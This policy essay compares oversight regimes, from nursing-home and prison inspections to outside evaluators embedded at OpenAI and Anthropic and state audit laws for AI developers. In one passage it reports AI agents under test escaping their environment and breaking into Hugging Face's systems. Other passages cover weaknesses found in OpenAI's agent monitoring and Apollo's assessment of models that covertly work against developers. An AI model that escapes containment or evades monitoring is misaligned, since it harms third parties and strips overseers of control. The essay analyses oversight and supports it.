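One option is to stop a home from admitting new residents while its inspection is overdue. If a full home with 100 beds loses four residents a month, it would have 12 empty beds after three months, and its owner would press the state to send an inspector. But people waiting in hospital for a bed would suffer, and the home would lose money because the state was late. The ban might be fair if the home could end it by paying for an inspection, under rules like Gujarat's current rules for auditors.

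Making the agency that missed the inspection pay for it would be better. For example, when a home goes 15 months without an inspection, the law could transfer the job to an approved contractor within 30 days and take the fee from the state agency's budget. No home would close, and no official would have to admit failure before the contractor stepped in. But an agency short of money would lose more of it. Congress could prevent this by setting aside a reserve for these inspections, though the agency would then have less reason to do the work itself.

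A similar rule could work for prisons. If a prison's inspection were overdue, an inspectorate from another region could automatically gain the right to enter, at the prison ministry's expense. The minister could also be required to explain the delay to a parliamentary committee within two weeks. Neither consequence would require emptying the prison, but both depend on people outside the ministry. The inspection won't happen if the second inspectorate has no spare staff, and the minister won't have to explain the delay if the committee never schedules a hearing.

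Any deadline with a serious consequence for missing it gives agencies a reason to rush inspections or redefine what counts as one. The Mine Safety and Health Administration counted visits to idle mines as inspections even though the only penalty for falling short was embarrassment. The law should therefore define a completed inspection, including the minimum hours on site and the areas inspectors must see. It should also require someone other than the inspecting agency to decide whether a visit qualifies.

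## Boards and evaluators invited in by AI companies

Most outside oversight of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, exists only because the companies agreed to it. A mine owner can't turn away a federal inspector, but an AI company that invites outsiders in chooses them, negotiates what they will see and can usually decline to have them back.

### Early boards at Google, Axon and OpenAI

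Google announced an external council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees petitioned against one of its members. Google had created the council by announcing it, so it needed only another announcement to dissolve it.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its ethics board for longer but didn't always follow its advice. In 2022, the board advised against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Within weeks, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. The resignations had more effect than the board's advice, but they left few members to judge the next proposal.

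OpenAI's board had far more power than either of these. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, so it had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and the board could not run the company without them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

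### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a permanent body meant to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. In 2023, Anthropic said it planned for the trustees to eventually choose a majority of its directors. This gives them more influence than an ethics board has, but replacing directors is a slow way to respond to a dangerous model.

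The trustees can also request an outside review of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post about the August 2026 report, Mowshowitz notes that they had not done so and argues that they should next time. Anthropic did invite SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but management chose the reviewer and the chapter. The trustees could have outsiders review parts of the report that management would not choose to submit.

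OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have gone to court to stop it. OpenAI promised them that directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions, and that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could require safety measures, up to halting a model's release.

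These promises are stronger than a company's own policy because OpenAI made them to officials who can sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these claims. An attorney general can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents, which no invited evaluator can do.

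### What evaluators could see before September 2026

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that, until recently, companies called in outsiders only shortly before a model's release. By then the company has usually set a launch date, and evaluators cannot see what happened during training or how staff have used the model.

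Even a government evaluator depended on what the company gave it. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own tests confirmed this. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Prison inspectors have the same problem when a governor reports that he has carried out a recommendation, but they can return to the prison to check.

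Evaluators got more access to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site, which grew to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged were considerably less reliable than human researchers.

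METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each also sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot that ended on 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose that it had done so.

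Readers of a summary like this can't tell whether the company removed anything, or how important it was. The terms did not keep all the bad news secret, since the evaluators published that they had found serious weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### The September pledge and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman made a similar promise the same day. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Outsiders who work inside an AI company like this are called embedded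 assessors.

The promise did not settle who would choose or pay the assessors. On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for assessors to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's three minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the assessors, have other significant business with them, or make any payment that depends on their findings.

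OpenAI made a second commitment on 29 September, when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports.

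A company could arguably satisfy the accord with much less than Altman had promised. An auditor can assess safety controls by reading the documents the company provides, but an assessor with an employee's access can also look for documents the company didn't think to provide, or preferred not to. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments in November, it described them as supporting its commitments under the accord. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from it.

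### The dismissal of three researchers

Two days after the accord, OpenAI announced that it had parted with three employees who worked on AI safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability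 to monitor its AI agents.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Wang warned that remaining employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

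OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account on 9 October. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. They alleged a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter covered, and denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not describe the breach.

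Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have a good reason to keep the details private, since publishing them could harm the former employees or disclose the same information again. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that managers enforced more strictly against critics.

The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to assessors, whichever account is right. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, and doesn't know which conversations, will probably say less. A written rule could reduce this risk, for example by letting staff discuss anything within an assessor's agreed scope and making the assessor responsible for keeping it confidential.

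The case also tested OpenAI's own oversight bodies. The researchers addressed their letter to board members and three other bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. The public answer came from the research leaders, who were defending their own decision. The committee may have looked into the matter privately, but saying so publicly would have been more reassuring than a denial from management.

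Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it has not, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. METR did not get everything it had asked for, and it already had better terms at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who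 work on AI risk.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly disagree with them as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are much better than those of the summer pilot at OpenAI. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

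METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier, so Anthropic could block its review. A new evaluator may need to earn a company's trust before it gets full access, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. But an evaluator that hopes to move to a higher tier also has a reason to please the company.

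Anthropic is directly paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic is funding the work itself because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Even if the pay does not depend on the findings, a partner in a project this large has a lot to lose if the relationship sours. In the Gujarat experiment, the same auditors reported more honestly when factories did not choose and pay them.

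METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If a company withdrew this access, METR's other work would be harder. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

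### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. All four evaluate AI models, but they will do different work on different terms.

| Assessor | What it will assess | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, with possible redactions |
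| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | Not reported | Not reported |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Not reported |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix problems | Not reported | Some lessons and findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, who could spend about 500 working days on site in total. The three people in the Hugging Face investigation spent at most 18 in total. ITPro and Mother Jones both describe all four agreements, but neither gives a duration for the other three assessors or says whether OpenAI is paying any of them.

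Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed published terms. OpenAI will provide code, data and training results related to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold information for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Only OpenAI knows what it has withheld, so Apollo has to trust OpenAI to apply that rule honestly.

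OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes the conclusion. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its findings and will list the questions it could not assess. Readers would then know that something was missing, unlike readers of the summary from the August pilot.

A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns by talking to staff. Apollo can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A reasonable argument for the rule is that an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But some of the most useful things employees know, such as pressure from a manager to meet a launch date, may not be written down anywhere. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

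METR will be able to set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one selected training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. A company could take extra care with a run that it knows outsiders will examine. If METR could also pick an earlier run at random, OpenAI would not know in advance which of its records METR would read.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than inspection, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. This may do more for safety than another public report, but it gives outsiders less of a check on OpenAI. Mowshowitz also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

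### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers say that OpenAI hasn't given its four outside assessors enough access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read employees' Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, one of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but other sources support its account of the restrictions.

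Restricting interviews to approved staff could easily hide a problem. Suppose 100 employees work on a model, five of them know of a serious failure, and OpenAI approves 20 people for interviews. Even if it picked the 20 at random, there would be about a 32 percent chance that none of the five was among them. A manager who knew about the failure could approve only people who didn't. American immigration inspectors interviewed detainees in private and found several problems that others might have missed. An employee worried about her job has similar reasons to want privacy.

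OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

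The lack of standards is a weaker defence than it would have been in September, because OpenAI had since gained a working example and a written proposal to copy. Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month before OpenAI signed its agreements. METR had also published proposals in October, including private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions, though no standards body had adopted them.

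| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Systems and records | Those related to agreed claims, models and periods | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use |
| Conversations with staff | With people OpenAI selects | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Approval to publish | Needed for information from staff that Apollo can't establish independently | Not needed |
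| Redactions | Apollo can explain their effect | METR can dispute them publicly |

The critics are right that the agreements do not provide employee-like access. Apollo believes that a truly independent assessment requires such access, and calls the pilot a first step. But a limited assessment is better than none, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, particularly since no one was forcing OpenAI to arrange one. OpenAI has more reason than most companies to worry about leaks if its account of the October dismissals is true. It could answer the criticism by setting a deadline for giving assessors the access Altman promised.

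### Unfavourable findings and missing evidence

Invited evaluators sometimes publish criticism of their hosts' work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR its broadest access five months later.

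METR's next major report on Anthropic came out on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slower pace and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said this work was separate from the commitment to embedded evaluators.

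Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the removed material includes METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year but wasn't confident about this. Without that analysis, other researchers can't judge how much weight to give METR's view.

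McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. The second argument is difficult to dismiss. A prison has no comparable reason to hide its inspection report, because publishing the number of broken showers doesn't make conditions worse in other prisons.

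A company could resolve part of this conflict by letting a second evaluator read the full report under the same confidentiality rules. The second evaluator would publish only whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary. Readers would then not have to rely on METR's judgement alone, though this would not satisfy someone who distrusts all the evaluators. The second review would also protect METR from the suspicion that it had exaggerated a finding nobody else could check.

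### How these arrangements could fail

The company chooses the assessor in both programmes, and there are few qualified candidates. METR took part in the Hugging Face investigation and the August pilot, and now has agreements with both companies. If it lost its funding or its best staff, both companies would lose an assessor at once. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control this oversight. A pooled fund could pay to train more assessors, and an outside body could then assign them to companies.

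Neither programme has a published interval after which an assessment becomes overdue. Apollo did not announce a start date for its four months at OpenAI. If OpenAI arranged no further work with Apollo that year, it would be without Apollo's assessors for eight of the 12 months and would not have missed an inspection. The companies could publish the date of each assessment in advance and explain any delay.

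Nobody has to respond to the assessors' findings by a set date, either. The board committee that the White House Accord calls for would be the obvious choice to respond. British ministers have 28 days to answer an Urgent Notification about a prison, and a company's committee could accept the same deadline. The committee should also let the assessors return to verify any repairs. METR and Redwood had not done this when they published their findings in October.

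A company may be able to get rid of an assessor by letting its engagement expire, as OpenAI can when Apollo's four months end. Altman and Amodei would face criticism for abandoning their pledges, but the criticism might not last long, and a new chief executive might feel less bound by the pledges. The contracts could require several months' notice before a company ends an assessment early and give the assessors the right to publish a final report, so that a company that wanted to end an assessment because of its findings would have to let the assessors publish them first.

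## Audits of AI developers required by law

A state can sue a company that ignores a legal duty to have an audit, whereas a company that ends an assessment it invited risks criticism. Most laws on audits of AI developers have not yet taken full effect, but New York City has required audits of AI hiring software since 2023, and the results are an early sign of how such a duty can fail.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

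New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to score, rank or screen job applicants, not to the companies that make the software. Each year, an employer must have an independent auditor compare how the software treats applicants of different sexes and races. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

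The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The city has told employers that they do not have to act on a bad result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

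Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each in late 2023. They found 18 employers with audits and 13 with notices to applicants. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, which covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants.

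### Why nobody can count the missing audits

These low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40 percent of the weight, and an interview and a CV 30 percent each, needs an audit. Another employer that uses the same software but weights all three equally probably doesn't. Applicants and researchers can't see these weights.

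An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, or it may not use covered software. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". Of the 267 employers in their sample with job ads in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. If half of the 267 used covered software, about 10 percent of those that did complied. If only one in ten used it, about 52 percent did. The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One had chosen not to use its software for jobs in New York, so the law may have had some effect that counting audits cannot measure.

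Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The largest penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500), and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Since December 2025, New York State law has expressly allowed claims based on a hiring practice's discriminatory effect, without proof of intent, so publishing a low ratio has become riskier. Auditors interviewed for a related study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, though some auditors thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short of that threshold.

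Even a published audit can be hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits lacked data on some applicants' sex or race, and that the missing data could change the result. In the example above, suppose the software also rejected 20 more applicants who hadn't stated their sex. If all 20 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 40/120, and the impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect.

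Missing audits would be easier to find if every employer above a certain size had to file each year either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered software. The city could then check a random sample of the statements and penalise false ones. It could also keep the audits in one public archive. Gerchick and colleagues found no such archive, and some employers and auditors had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether anything has improved.

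### How the city enforced the law

New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, but many did not reach the department that could investigate them. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt from a firm that offers the audits the law requires, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

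The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and the data they used. The department had taken the 32 names from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed companies with posted audits, so its review could not identify companies that had failed to post one.

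The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although its methods were unlikely to reveal any. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Wright and colleagues interpret the law as not allowing the department to start investigations on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so.

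Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and the mayor has expanded its budget and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list the hiring software they use before the department contacts them. But the firm sells compliance advice, and its prediction of stricter enforcement doesn't show that the department has found more missing audits.

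### Illinois requires audits, California regulates auditors

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year.

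The auditor mostly checks whether the company kept its own promises. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, but the company decides where to set them. A company could promise to test each model and release it only if its own experts consider the risk acceptable. If those experts misjudged a dangerous model, the company could release it and still pass the audit.

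Nursing-home inspectors, by contrast, check homes against a standard the government wrote. Illinois had a practical reason not to write one for AI developers, because experts do not yet agree on how to measure many of these risks. An auditor can still check whether a company kept its promises, but a company with a vague framework will find it easier to pass.

California's legislature approved yearly audits of AI developers before Illinois did. SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have required them from 2026, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it over concerns about premature regulation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. A 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, also included yearly audits but delayed them so that a "nascent" auditing industry could grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy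 and Consumer Protection Committee. The final version of SB 53 left out the yearly audits.

California has begun to regulate auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, but neither creates a general duty to be audited. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's internal controls meet the requirements of state law. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the past 12 months. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the registry.

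SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for independent verification organizations, private assessors that have shown the state they can evaluate AI risks. A company sued over harm from its model can point to an audit under this law. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to Mondaq. This gives a company some reason to pay for an audit, but less if it expects an unfavourable result, because the findings could also help the person suing it.

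An earlier version of the bill would have had a new commission set standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final laws give the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, so California does not have to appoint commissioners first.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that made some deadlines about a year earlier. The agency must publish the rules for the credential by 1 May 2027. It must also open the registry that year, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. Meeting an early deadline may not achieve its purpose, because the state could finish the registry on time and still have no audits to register anyone for.

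### California's proposals of November 2026

The same order asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's AI laws. Their recommendations, published on 18 November, would go much further than the September laws. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The recommendations are not law, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December.

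Several of the proposals deal with auditors' independence. CalMatters reports that California would license verification organizations and could revoke the licence of any that was not independent or competent enough. The experts also want the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, as Gujarat's regulator did with factories. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them.

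If the state assigned auditors, that pressure would ease but probably not disappear. An auditor could still hope for other work from the company, and so few groups are qualified that the state might have only two or three to choose from. A company could also reasonably object to giving an auditor it did not choose access to its most valuable secrets. The state could let the company reject one assigned auditor for a stated reason, such as a close tie to a competitor, but not let it choose the replacement.

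Another proposal would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, not to the officials who supervise audits. If audits remained voluntary, the surcharge would also discourage them. For example, a 10 percent surcharge would add $200,000 to the price of a $2 million audit. A flat yearly fee on every large developer would raise money without making audits more expensive.

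Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will be responsible for carrying out these plans. He has said he will move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the part of his statement that CalMatters quotes does not mention audits.

### Objections to required audits

Some critics think required audits will be too weak. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, has heard from evaluators who are careful about what they say because they want companies to let them back in. She also worries that companies will run tests to reassure the public rather than to find problems. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the risk to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.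 She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for an assessor to persuade them to make deeper changes. An engineer who speaks freely to an evaluator her employer invited may answer an official auditor through a lawyer.

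This is a good reason to keep voluntary assessments alongside required ones. It doesn't justify relying on voluntary assessments alone, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite anyone in. A required audit can also be useful even when a company does only the minimum, if that minimum includes access to records the company would rather not show.

Anthropic has said it is encouraged that the California report advances the discussion of independent evaluation. The White House has been among the opponents of state rules, and argues that companies should not have to follow a patchwork of state laws.

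### New York State, Europe and the federal government

New York State's RAISE Act does not require yearly audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act's definitions and thresholds closely match those of the California and Illinois laws. New York could therefore add an audit requirement like Illinois's without rewriting the rest of the act.

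The RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and parts of the European Union's AI Act generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Disclosure alone does not give outsiders the access they need to check developers' claims, and the Illinois audits are meant to fill that gap.

Congress could override the state laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended barring states from regulating AI development, but the recommendation has no legal force. A draft bill that became public in June would impose a three-year ban on states enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). If a ban like this started in January 2027 and covered the Illinois law, the state could not enforce its audit requirement in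 2028 or 2029.

Another bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would write testing requirements into federal law. A national rule could be better than separate state rules because a company could have one thorough audit instead of several overlapping ones. Illinois's law lets a company comply by following a federal rule that the state has recognised as equivalent, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. If Congress banned state audit requirements without creating federal ones, only voluntary assessments would remain.

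### How the laws compare

The table rates the laws on each of the five tasks. "Present" means a law has a rule in force for the task, "untested" means it has a rule that has not yet produced results, and "absent" means it has no rule.

| Law | Appointing an auditor | Keeping to a timetable | Getting a true picture | Getting a response | Surviving opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Present: the employer hires one | Present: every year | Present but weak: auditors must be independent, but the rules say little about access | Absent: employers need not act on results | Absent: enforcement depends on the department's budget |
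| Illinois SB 315 | Untested: the developer hires one | Untested: every year from 2028 | Untested: access to necessary materials | Absent: no duty to answer the auditor | Untested: developers' fees pay for administration |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Absent: no general duty to have an audit | Absent | Untested: independence rules and a registry | Untested: reports must include remedies | Untested: an existing agency runs the system |
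| New York State RAISE Act | Absent: no yearly audit | Absent | No required audit | No required audit | No required audit |

New York City sets a yearly deadline for audits, but the deadline fails in practice. The Comptroller found that the department did not routinely track the dates of employers' audits, so it could not know which were overdue.

### Judging a bill: the Illinois law task by task

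The Illinois law is the most useful model for judging a new bill because it has a rule for most of the tasks. The details below come from the engrossed bill, a version printed before the governor signed it, so the final wording may differ.

Under the Illinois law, the developer must appoint the auditor. If it doesn't, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the law covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Nobody else can appoint the auditor. A stronger bill would let the state choose one after 60 days, at the company's expense. The law also requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but no official has to approve them beforehand. Illinois could solve this by accepting only auditors with California's credential.

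The bill requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor and to publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could hire its first auditor in December 2028, receive the report six months later and publish it in July 2029, 18 months after the requirement began. A bill should set a date by which the report must be public, because the date an auditor is hired does little to determine when anyone will learn the findings.

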